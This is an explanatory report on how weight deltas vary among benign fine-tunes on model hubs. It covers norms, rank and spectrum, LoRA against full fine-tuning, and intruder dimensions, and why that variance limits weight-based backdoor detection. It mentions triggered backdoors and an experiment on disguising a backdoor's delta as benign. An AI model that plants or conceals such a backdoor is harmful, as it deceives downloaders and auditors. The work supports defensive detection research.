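# How Much Weight Deltas Vary Across Benign Fine-Tunes on Model Hubs, and What That Means for Backdoor Detection

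## What a weight delta is and how it is measured

A weight delta is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned AI model and those of the public model it was made from. A neural network, such as a large language model, consists mostly of matrices of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. Training from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a base model, a finished model published by a company such as Alibaba or Meta, and train it further on their own data to produce a fine-tune. Developers share both kinds of model on model hubs, websites where anyone can download them, and Hugging Face runs the largest hub.

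Anyone who downloads a fine-tune is trusting its maker about what it was trained to do. One danger is a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might write sound code unless a request contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it adds a security hole. Ordinary testing seldom finds a backdoor because the tester would have to use the trigger by chance.

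Some detectors therefore work on the weights. The base model is public, so an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The difference contains every change the fine-tuner made, including any backdoor. The subtraction removes the general language ability that both models share, which would otherwise obscure the backdoor. It also removes any backdoor already in the base model, so the method covers only tampering during fine-tuning. Honest fine-tuning changes the weights too, and the detector has to distinguish those changes from malicious ones.

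### The measures, on one small matrix

Write W for a matrix in the base model and W′ for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The weight delta is ΔW = W′ − W, entry by entry. Real matrices have thousands of rows, but three are enough for the arithmetic:

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&-0.20&0.40\\0.20&0.80&-0.40\\-0.40&0.20&0.60\end{pmatrix}\qquad
W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&-0.17&0.40\\0.23&0.85&-0.40\\-0.40&0.20&0.61\end{pmatrix}
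$$

$$
\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.03&0\\0.03&0.05&0\\0&0&0.01\end{pmatrix}
$$

The size of a matrix is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For W that is √1.96 = 1.4, and for ΔW it is √0.0069, or about 0.083. The **relative delta norm** is the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of W. Here it is 0.083 / 1.4 = 0.059, so fine-tuning changed this matrix by 5.9% of its size. Dividing by the norm of W lets an auditor compare matrices of different dimensions.

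*FM-Delta* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing fine-tuned models, uses two other measures instead of this ratio. The first averages the absolute differences between entries within each layer and then over layers, which gives 0.17 / 9, or 0.019, in the example. The second is cosine similarity, which treats the two sets of weights as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It can be close to 1 even when the delta is sizable, and for W and W′ it is 0.999. *FM-Delta* reports averages above 0.98 in all four model families examined, but a cosine of exactly 0.98 already implies a relative delta norm of about 20% or more.

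The norm measures the size of the change but not how it is spread across different directions. To measure that, an auditor computes the **singular values** of ΔW. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern, and the singular value is the strength of that effect. In this example, ΔW turns the input pattern (1, 1, 0) into (0.08, 0.08, 0), which is the same pattern at strength 0.08. The strength is 0.02 for (1, −1, 0) and 0.01 for (0, 0, 1). These three strengths are the singular values, and their squares add up to the squared norm, 0.0069.

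**Effective rank** is the number of singular directions needed to hold most of the delta, where "most" is a chosen threshold, usually a share of the variance (the sum of the squared singular values). In this delta, the first direction holds 0.0064 of 0.0069, or 92.8%, and the first two hold 98.6%. The effective rank is therefore 1 at a threshold of 90%, 2 at 95% and 3 at 99%. Two papers may report different effective ranks simply because they used different thresholds.

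**Spectral entropy** needs no threshold. It is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, of the shares p obtained by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all. In this example the sum is 0.11, the shares are 0.727, 0.182 and 0.091, and the entropy is 0.76. With three singular values, entropy ranges from 0, when only one is non-zero, to ln 3 = 1.10, when all are equal. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate. The convention matters here too, because squaring the singular values before normalising them would give 0.30 for the same matrix.

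The **share of unchanged weights** is the fraction of entries in ΔW that are zero, here four of nine, or 44%. In practice, the number format affects this share as much as the training does. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for large models, can only represent values about 0.004 apart between 0.5 and 1. If training moves a weight from 0.600 to 0.601, both values round to the same stored number, and the auditor finds no change.

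The **layer profile** describes how the delta's norm is distributed across a model's matrices. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another, and three MLP matrices, which process each position separately. That makes 224 deltas per fine-tune, not counting the embedding and output matrices. Suppose a toy model has only two matrices, an attention matrix with the ΔW above and an MLP matrix with a delta of norm 0.048. The squared norms are 0.0069 and 0.0023, so the attention matrix accounts for 75% of the total and the MLP matrix for 25%. Large matrices have larger delta norms simply because they have more entries, so a careful profile also gives each matrix's relative delta norm.

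### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and does not limit the rank of ΔW. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W it adapts. B has as many rows as W and r columns, while A has r rows and as many columns as W. The delta is ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where α/r is a scaling factor and the developer chooses both r and α. This delta has at most r non-zero singular values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the small example above, an adapter with r = 1 and α = 2 could have the column (0.2, 0.2, 0) as B and the row (0.1, 0.1, 0) as A. Their product has four entries of 0.02, which scaling doubles to 0.04. The result reproduces the strongest direction of the earlier ΔW and drops the other two. An auditor who left out the scaling factor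 here would report half the true delta.

Developers publish LoRA results in two ways. Some upload only the small adapter file, from which the auditor can compute ΔW without subtracting the base weights. Others add the product of the adapter matrices to the base weights and upload the full-size model, so a full-size file could come from either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

### What is on the hub

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. The total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or roughly 2,500 new models a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese summary of the company's summer report. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Hugging Face (2026) had put the share at about half in March. New uploads alone cannot explain so large a jump, so the two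 reports must have counted differently. On either count, a large share of the models in a scan of the hub are ones that hardly anyone has examined.

Only some of these models are fine-tunes with a known parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees through 1.86 million models, using only the links that uploaders had recorded, and found about 191,000 pairs in which one model was listed as a fine-tune of another. It counted adapters, merges (blends of several models) and quantised copies (the same weights in fewer bits) separately. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reported 447,457 fine-tuned models in early 2025, or 99.64% of the models it counted, and considered this a conservative figure because missing metadata hides some fine-tunes. The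 second count is probably higher because it defines "fine-tuned" more broadly.

Adapters are a minority of uploads in the samples that count them separately. Wang and colleagues drew 1,742 repositories at random from five popular model families and found 388 adapters, or 22%. Ning and colleagues had earlier counted 7,392 full-size fine-tunes and 1,539 adapters across six popular base models, so adapters made up 17%. Both samples are more than a year old, and some of the full-size models must contain LoRA updates that their makers had already merged into the weights.

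The fine-tunes crowd around a few bases. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Newer figures count whole families of models instead of single bases, and they point the same way. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which leaves out models with five downloads or fewer, reports that fine-tunes concentrated further during 2025 on the models of five organisations, with Alibaba's Qwen family in front. The count of Qwen derivatives has climbed through Hugging Face's reports this year:

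| Hugging Face report | Qwen derivatives | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | more than 113,000 | Hugging Face |
| Summer 2026 | 151,448 | Constellation Research |
| Autumn 2026 | more than 170,000 | 凤凰网 |

The summer figure, which Constellation Research quotes, was 4.7 times the count for Meta's Llama, and Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day. The autumn figure comes from a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Looser counting rules give larger totals. Hugging Face's March total exceeds 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. "Derivatives" also include adapters and quantised copies, not only fine-tunes.

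Hugging Face's *PERM-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* page describes a single user's upload, one of 3,027 listed fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its description file is empty, so an auditor can't learn the recipe from it (the method, data, learning rate and other training choices). The declared parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. The immediate parent is the right base here because subtracting it isolates this user's changes, while subtracting Qwen2.5-7B would leave Alibaba's instruction training in the delta as well. Laufer and colleagues found family trees with chains nearly 40 generations long. Some uploaders also name the wrong parent or none, so an auditor may first have to work out which model to subtract.

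### Near the base, far from other families

The weights themselves help with that. Wang and colleagues, whose compression system zLLM (later ZipLLM) saves space by storing fine-tunes as differences from their bases, subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three of its fine-tunes. Each time, the differences formed a narrow bell shape around zero. They then subtracted the same Llama weights from three models in the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family. These differences spread much more widely and had less structure, even though Mistral's architecture is almost identical to Llama's apart from the embedding and output matrices. Two models with the same architecture can have very different weights if their training began from different random numbers. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm are nearly at right angles to each other, so the relative delta norm between them is roughly √2, or 141%, compared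 with 5.9% in the small example.

Wang and colleagues defined a second measure, bit distance, to sort models into families automatically. It is the number of bits that differ between corresponding weights in two models, averaged over all the weights. Among 311 models from the Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, models from the same family formed dense clusters with few links to the rest. A fine-tune differed from its base mostly in the least significant bits of each weight, and the sign bit almost never changed. Differences between models from separate families were spread almost evenly across all bit positions except one or two in the exponent.

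A cut-off of 4 bits distinguished same-family pairs from cross-family pairs with 93.5% accuracy, but the exact cut-off deserves some caution. Wang and colleagues also simulated fine-tuning with bell-shaped distributions of weights and changes. The simulated fine-tunes were between 3.5 and 6 bits from their base, so a cut-off of 4 ought to reject many real relatives. The simulated range also misses the lightest fine-tunes, because a model that changed nothing is at a distance of 0. Users often re-upload popular base models unchanged, and about 1.18 million of the 5.69 million model files that Wang and colleagues checked were exact duplicates of others. The broad separation between families does not depend on the cut-off, since the weight-by-weight differences also show it.

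Detecting a backdoor is harder than telling model families apart, because a backdoored model is also a fine-tune. It shares its base with thousands of benign fine-tunes (those with no backdoor), and its weights can be just as close to that base. A weight-based detector can use only the size of the deviation from the base, the number of directions it spans, and the layers it affects. Benign training changes all of these measures too. An auditor therefore can't treat a relative delta norm of 5.9%, with 93% of the variance in one direction, as evidence of a backdoor without knowing how often benign models have similar values.

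So the auditor needs a reference population of benign fine-tunes to compare with the suspect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has about 3,000 candidates, though nobody has certified them free of backdoors. Most of the 4,069 bases outside Bhandari and colleagues' top 52 may have only a handful. How much the auditor can conclude from a deviation depends on how widely benign fine-tunes vary, which depends first of all on how people train them.

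## How learning rate, training length and data set the size of a delta

Most people fine-tune with the Adam algorithm or its close variant AdamW. At each training step, the software computes a gradient from a small batch of examples. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's error would rise if that weight increased. Older methods move each weight in proportion to its gradient, but Adam divides out the gradient's size, so the length of a step depends almost entirely on the learning rate, a number the developer chooses. An auditor who knows the learning rate and the number of steps can therefore estimate the size of a delta without seeing the data.

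### The estimate

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. With learning rate η, the update is

$$
w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}
$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same for many steps, m and √v are equal in size and the weight moves by η each time. After T steps it has moved ηT, which is about the most it can move. If the sign of the gradient flips at random instead, most of the moves cancel, as in a random walk, and the weight typically ends up η√T from where it began.

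The averaging in m does not change the answer in the second case. With the usual setting, m averages gradients over about ten steps. Random signs partly cancel, so a single step is only about 0.23η long. But each gradient influences the next ten or so steps, so neighbouring steps tend to go in the same direction. Over a long run, the two effects offset each other.

With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, each weight moves by 2 × 10⁻⁵ × √1,000, or 0.00063, if the updates have random signs, and by 0.02 if the signs agree. Dividing these figures by the typical (root-mean-square) size of a base weight gives the relative delta norms. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) reports a norm of 1,427.2 for Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions, so its typical weight is 0.07. Its relative delta norm would be 0.9% with random signs and 29% with agreeing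 signs. The same recipe produces a larger relative delta in a model with smaller weights.

### What people have measured

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Laya for four epochs (passes through the data) on 2,818 examples in batches of 8. If their software took one step per batch, it took about 1,410 steps. The main body of the network trained at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the output head (the last few layers, which produce the network's answer) at 10⁻⁴. If the software also used Adam, and the updates had random signs, the whole delta would have a norm of about 27. The measured norm was 6.34, which is less than a quarter of that estimate and 0.44% of the base norm.

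The estimate is more accurate for proportions. The head has 6.3% of the weights, but its learning rate was four times that of the other weights, so each of its weights should contribute sixteen times as much to the squared norm. By this estimate, the head accounts for 52% of the squared change. Khan and colleagues also trained variants of the fine-tune with altered data, and in those the head's share was 49–52%.

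*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used almost the same training recipe as the worked example. Khilar trained the benign fine-tunes of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, on 1,368 short question-and-answer examples in batches of 8 for six epochs, or 1,026 steps, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Their deltas were 0.06–0.11% of the base norm. If SmolLM2's weights are about as large as Laya's, the random-sign estimate is 8 to 15 times too high.

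Companies' own releases are at the other end. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, compared base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2 families with the instruction, chat and code versions made from them. Across eight configurations, the mean relative distance stayed below 13% and varied with model size, architecture and training recipe. Qwen2.5-Coder, which the paper classes as independently trained, fell far outside this range. Its cosine similarity to its counterpart was only about 0.64, which corresponds to a relative distance of about 85% if the two have equal norms.

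| Fine-tunes | Relative delta norm | Weights covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, about 1,000 steps on short questions | 0.06–0.11% | attention and MLP input matrices in early layers | Khilar |
| Laya, four epochs on 2,818 examples | 0.44% | all weights, including the faster-trained head | Khan and colleagues |
| Companies' post-trained models, eight configurations | below 13% | average over blocks of weights | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |

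The smallest value and the ceiling for companies' models differ by a factor of about 200, partly because different weights were measured. Khilar froze the embedding table and measured only matrices that read a layer's input. In Laya, about half of the squared change is probably in the head, and leaving the head out would cut the delta's norm from 6.34 to about 4.5. Such differences change the result by a factor of about two, which is too little to explain the whole gap.

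*TopoTuner* (2026) reports a "mean relative change" of 12.57% for Qwen3-8B-Base, 26.12% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.57% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These percentages do not belong in the table because they are calculated by dividing each weight's change by that weight's own size and then averaging. A weight of 0.00001 that doubles counts as much as a weight of 0.1 that doubles, although the first adds almost nothing to the Frobenius norm. The figures are therefore compatible with relative delta norms below 1%. They still show that the same method and dataset can change one base model twice as much as another.

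### Why the estimate runs high

Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first few per cent of steps and then lower it towards zero. A linear decline to zero reduces the random-sign estimate to 58% of η√T and the agreeing-sign maximum to half of ηT. A cosine-shaped decline reduces them to 61% and half. The schedule therefore accounts for at most a factor of two, much less than the gap in Khilar's models.

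Gradients that fade during training matter more. Adam cancels the size of a gradient only if that size is steady. When gradients shrink, v still includes the larger earlier ones, so the steps get shorter. With a common setting, v averages over about 1,000 steps, which can be an entire fine-tuning run. With Khilar's setting it averaged over only about 20, but the constant ε shortened the steps in those models. In one set of training runs, Khilar noted that the error converged to numerically zero, and the gradient vanished with it. Most software sets ε to 10⁻⁸. In a model with 360 million weights, the typical gradient drops below that once the overall gradient norm falls under about 0.0002, and from then on Adam hardly changes the weights.

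A delta can also be smaller than the random-sign figure. Once a weight is near its best value, a step that overshoots it produces a gradient pointing back, so successive steps cancel more than they would with random signs.

Rounding also removes small changes. Laya is stored in half precision, and 16% of its weights were bit-for-bit identical after fine-tuning. The share was 6–7% in the encoder layers that Khan and colleagues list, 2% in the faster-trained head, and 81% in the embedding table, presumably because most of the vocabulary never occurred in the training texts. Rounding can remove many more changes if the software keeps the weights in BF16 during training itself. Near 0.07, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0005 apart, so a weight of 0.07 that is updated in steps of 0.00002 rounds back to its old value every time. Training software can avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights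 in 32-bit precision.

Weight decay can increase or decrease the delta's norm. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the learning rate times a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a coefficient of 0.1, this reduces the weights by 0.2% over 1,000 steps, which is about twice the largest delta Khilar measured, and Khilar used no weight decay. Over 40,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the reduction reaches about 8%. Weight decay usually adds to the delta because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards the base model.

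Weight decay holds the weights in place only in much longer training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) tracked the norms of a language model's matrices through all 80,957 steps of its original training. The norms of two kinds of attention matrix stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens (word fragments). From then on, decay offset the gradients, and the learning rate times the decay coefficient determined the pace of change. At fine-tuning learning rates, reaching that balance would take on the order of 500,000 steps, so few uploads on a hub will be near it.

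### Longer training

Khilar ran a small controlled test of learning rate and training length as part of a study of how attackers might disguise a backdoor. Khilar took copies of GPT-2-medium whose first six layers still had their base values, and trained those layers on benign data. The table gives the norm of those layers' delta as a multiple of the median for ordinary benign fine-tunes.

| Training of the first six layers | Delta norm, benign median = 1 |
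|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 0.49 |
| 2 epochs | 0.48 |
| 4 epochs | 0.67 |
| 8 epochs | 0.86 |
| 8 epochs at a quarter of the learning rate | 0.25 |

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced the norm to 29%, close to the proportional change that the estimate predicts. Training length had a weaker effect. Eight times as many steps multiplied the norm by 1.76, whereas a random walk would give 2.83. These figures are medians over only four models, and gradients were probably small from the start because the rest of the network could already do the task. Still, misjudging the learning rate would throw off an auditor's estimate of the norm more than misjudging the number of epochs.

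Ning and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for slow growth. Write w_p for the base weights and w_f for the fine-tuned weights. Their theorem bounds the expected distance after T steps:

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_f-w_p\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}{\beta}+C_1\sqrt{\ln T}+C_2\,T^{1/4}
$$

Here σ measures the noise in the gradients, and β is an upper limit on how sharply the error surface curves. C₁ and C₂ are constants that grow with the gap between the base model's error on the new data and the best achievable error. For large T, the last term dominates, so sixteen times as many steps would only double the bound.

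The theorem covers plain gradient descent, in which steps are proportional to gradients, on a convex (bowl-shaped) error surface, with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t. Fine-tuning with Adam meets neither of the first two conditions and seldom the third. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the squared length of the total displacement by the sum of the squared step lengths. Two steps of length 1 in the same direction make a displacement of 2, whose square is 4, but their squared lengths sum to only 2. The bound holds only if the steps do not, on balance, point the same way, as in the random-sign case. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the fourth-root law for a run whose gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

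Ning and colleagues' measurements do show slow growth. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the distance from the base rose from 0.66 to 0.74 and from 0.65 to 0.71 for the language model BERT on two tasks, and from 0.21 to 0.25 for an image classifier. These increases of 9–19% are smaller than the 32% that growth with the fourth root of T would give, or the 73% for a random walk. However, a declining learning rate alone could produce the same flattening. If the rate fell linearly to zero over those 1,200 steps, a random walk would grow by only 19% after step 400.

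Late steps also change the model's behaviour less, so a fine-tune with a delta twice as large as another's has not necessarily learned twice as much. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) divides the shift in a model's outputs after fine-tuning by the shift from a random weight change of the same size. In supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) of Qwen2.5-0.5B at three learning rates, this ratio fell as the delta grew, roughly in proportion to the relative delta norm raised to a power between −0.7 and −1.7. At a power of −1, doubling the delta halves the ratio. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they moved Laya's weights in a straight line from base to fine-tune. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 85.1% in the first 30% of the distance, and reached 92.6% at the end.

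### More data

More data and more training can have opposite effects on the norm. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) trained 210 LoRA adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of one to six pictures, with every other setting fixed, including the number of steps. The norm fell as the number of pictures rose. The relation was strong enough that a simple classifier using only the norms of the layers identified the right number of pictures 65% of the time, against 17% for guessing.

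Salama and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that a model memorises a few pictures sooner than many and that its weights grow as it memorises. The Adam estimate suggests a mechanism. When training repeats the same picture, the gradients should largely agree and keep moving the weights in one direction, whereas varied pictures move them in different directions. One of their tests, which flipped pictures horizontally during training, fits this account. Flipping adds variety without adding pictures, and it cut the accuracy of their best classifier from 86% to 60% on sets of up to 50 pictures.

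There are two good reasons to doubt that the same holds for language models on a hub. First, their developers usually fix the number of epochs, not the number of steps, so doubling the data doubles the steps and raises the random-walk estimate by 41%. Second, memorisation affects their gradients differently. An image generator of this kind learns to remove random noise from pictures, and because the noise is new at every step, its error never reaches zero and its gradients persist. A language model can memorise a small set of answers almost perfectly, after which its gradients vanish, as happened to Khilar's model.

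The evidence from text models on whether more data means a larger delta is mixed, and depends on what the experimenters held fixed. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so their three variants with 27% more training examples than the plain recipe also took 27% more steps. These variants ended 1.08 to 1.11 times as far from the plain fine-tune as a second run of the plain recipe did, close to the 1.07 expected from independent random walks of those lengths. A variant with no extra examples ended 0.97 times as far. Ning and colleagues instead trained GPT2-1.5B for the same number of steps on each of five text collections, and the delta was larger on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. These contain only about one and two million words, while WikiText-103, another of the five, contains roughly a hundred million. The image adapters show the same pattern. Ning and colleagues attribute the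 larger deltas to a greater mismatch between those texts and GPT-2's original training data, which enters their constants C₁ and C₂. Neither experiment varied the amount of data alone, so the effects of repetition and mismatch remain hard to separate.

The narrowness of the data probably also affects how consistently the gradients agree. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) plotted the LoRA weights of six language-model fine-tunes at successive points in training, and each run followed its own nearly straight path. This is some evidence that the gradients' signs agree, although a plot in a few dimensions tends to show a run's consistent direction and hide the scatter around it.

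### A new random seed

Even two runs of one recipe on the same data end at different weights, because the random seed decides, among other things, the order of the examples. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, an image-text model, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. The 50 models lay a mean distance of 13.133 from their averaged weights, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.03%. The norm and angle of each layer's weights, measured from the base model, were also nearly constant across runs. Jang and colleagues found the same regularity with other architectures, optimisers and datasets, each time among runs that shared a recipe.

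The models were all about the same distance from the centre, but in different directions. When Jang and colleagues averaged two, three or five of them, the distance to the centre fell to 9.19, 7.44 and 5.63, almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number averaged, as expected for independent random errors. A delta in these experiments is thus the sum of a part that every seed shares and a random part whose length hardly varies.

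In Laya, the random part of a delta is larger than the shared part. Khan and colleagues' four runs of the plain recipe ended 6.61 to 6.82 apart from each other, while the first run ended 6.34 from the base. The cosine between the deltas of two seeds was about 0.42, so roughly 42% of a delta's squared length came from the shared part. An auditor who retrained a suspect model with its exact recipe could predict the size of its delta well, but should not expect the two deltas to match weight by weight.

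The spread is wider for single matrices or small groups of them, since fewer weights average out the randomness. Jang and colleagues saw much more variation when they compared single rows of matrices. Khilar worked with groups of two or three matrices in the early layers, and divided each benign model's delta norm by the benign median for the same group. The resulting bands show the full range across models and groups:

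| Base model | Lowest ratio to benign median | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.960 | 1.047 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.852 | 1.199 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.595 | 1.274 |

Benign delta norms for SmolLM2 stayed within about 5% of the median. For Qwen, the largest norm was more than twice the smallest, even though the models were trained with the same recipe. The Qwen models had learned the task poorly, with 57% accuracy on ordinary prompts compared with about 88% for SmolLM2, so they may have stopped at less comparable points in training. Both ranges also come from only a few benign models per base, and adding more models could widen them but not narrow them.

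All three bands apply only if the auditor knows the training recipe. The quarter-rate run on GPT-2 produced a delta with 29% of the full-rate run's norm, and a benign fine-tune whose delta shrank by the same factor would fall far below even the Qwen band. Khilar's detector flagged two benign models whose only unusual feature was a lower learning rate.

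## Rank and spectrum under full fine-tuning and under adapters

Two deltas with the same norm can spread it over very different numbers of singular directions, such as 16 and 4,000. Some weight-based detectors measure this spread, on the theory that a backdoor needs only a few strong directions because it ties one trigger to one response. But among benign fine-tunes, the spread depends heavily on whether the developer used full fine-tuning or LoRA, and on the LoRA settings.

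### Exact rank and effective rank

The exact rank of a delta is the number of its non-zero singular values. In a LoRA delta, (α/r)·BA, every column is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so the exact rank can't exceed r, however long training lasts.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit. The gradient for one weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token. A batch of eight texts with 100 tokens each can produce a gradient of rank 800, so the sum of six batches' gradients could have full rank in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Adam also divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, which usually raises the rank further, and rounding adds small errors in every direction. The delta ends up with nearly full exact rank even if a few directions hold almost all of its norm.

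Effective rank ignores the negligible directions, but researchers define it in several ways. The table shows its value under the common definitions for the small ΔW from the first section (singular values 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01) and for a large matrix of independent Gaussian noise. The entropy rank is e raised to the power of the spectral entropy.

| Measure | Small example, 3 × 3 | Pure noise, 4,096 × 4,096 |
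|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 3 | 4,096 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 1 | about 2,090 |
| Stable rank: squared norm ÷ squared largest singular value | 1.08 | about 1,020 |
| Participation ratio: (Σσ²)² ÷ Σσ⁴ | 1.16 | about 2,050 |
| Entropy rank from squared singular values | 1.34 | about 2,480 |
| Entropy rank from unsquared singular values | 2.14 | about 3,300 |

For the same noise matrix, the largest effective rank is more than three times the smallest.

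### Full fine-tunes: high rank or low?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for high-rank deltas in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of mostly Python code and computed the singular values of the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and the delta. In one 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, the base and fine-tuned spectra were almost the same, and about half of the singular vectors explained 90% of the variance in each. The delta's spectrum had a similar shape, with smaller singular values. For pure noise, 51% of the singular vectors are needed to explain 90% of the variance, so by this measure the delta was spread about as widely as noise.

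In a related comparison, Biderman and colleagues added two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of Gaussian noise, the second at a tenth of the magnitude of the first, and found that the spectrum of the first hardly changed. A full-rank change can thus leave the spectrum of the weights almost the same. An auditor has to decompose the delta itself, because comparing the singular values of the two models could miss the change.

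At the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens or roughly 320 steps, the deltas' rank was already 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, and it rose with further training. MLP matrices had higher ranks than attention matrices, and the first and last layers had lower ranks than the middle ones. The optimiser, LionW, may have contributed to the high ranks. It uses only the sign of each averaged gradient entry, so a weight with a tiny, noisy gradient moves as far as any other.

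Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older text model, on eight language-understanding tasks. The deltas' singular values fell off quickly, and their effective ranks were well below those of the base matrices. They then kept only the r strongest directions of each delta and measured accuracy. The table shows the results for four of the tasks.

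| Task | Whole delta | r = 8 | r = 64 | r = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 94.9% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 90.1% | 83.7% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.2% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 92.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. MNLI and QQP needed more directions than the other tasks, and Ryu and colleagues note that they took about 37 times as long to train. This is consistent with Llama-2-7B, where rank grew during training on 20 billion tokens, far more than any of these tasks provides. The models also differ, as RoBERTa-Large's attention matrices have only 1,024 rows.

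Definitions also explain part of the difference. Retained accuracy measures how many directions the task needs, but the discarded directions may still hold much of the delta's norm. Biderman and colleagues suggest that performing a task may require fewer directions than accurately reproducing the weights. Ryu and colleagues report effective rank as a ratio to the base matrix, so a low ratio can still mean hundreds of directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues fully fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa-base on MNLI and found effective ranks consistently above 400, out of a maximum of 768.

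More recent figures for ordinary fine-tunes of large models lie in between. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for 1,000 steps and found that the deltas had participation ratios of about 385 and 345, less than a fifth of the value for noise. This supports a caveat from Biderman and colleagues, who analysed only continued pretraining and thought instruction tuning might give lower ranks. An auditor can therefore expect a benign full fine-tune of a 7–8B model to spread its delta over hundreds or thousands of directions, depending on the training.

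### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for traces of the delta in the fine-tuned matrix W′ itself. They call a singular vector of W′ an **intruder dimension** if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the base matrix W is below a threshold ε. Their algorithm counts intruders as follows:

1. Compute the singular vectors of W and W′.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of W′. The main experiments used k = 10.
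3. For each one, find its highest cosine similarity to any singular vector of W.
4. Count it as an intruder if that value is below ε, for example 0.5.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can be unlike every member of a complete set of directions, because one that leans equally towards all of them has a cosine of only 1/64, or 0.016, with each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256 and of RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16, but almost none in full fine-tunes. A Llama-2-7B adapter with r = 2048, trained on mathematics, had none and closely resembled a full fine-tune. During training, the singular values of individual intruders grew, so the intruders moved towards the top of the spectrum while their directions kept changing. At r = 8, training on more data produced more intruders. Changing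 the random seed made a negligible difference.

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ most clearly in the number of intruder dimensions among the strongest singular vectors. LoRA usually still had more intruder dimensions when larger shares of the spectrum were examined, but the two methods had very similar distributions for Llama-2-7B trained on code.

Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast with a threshold. Let σ₁(BA) be the largest singular value of the adapter product. Their theory predicts an intruder when

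$$
\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1(BA) > \bar\theta
$$

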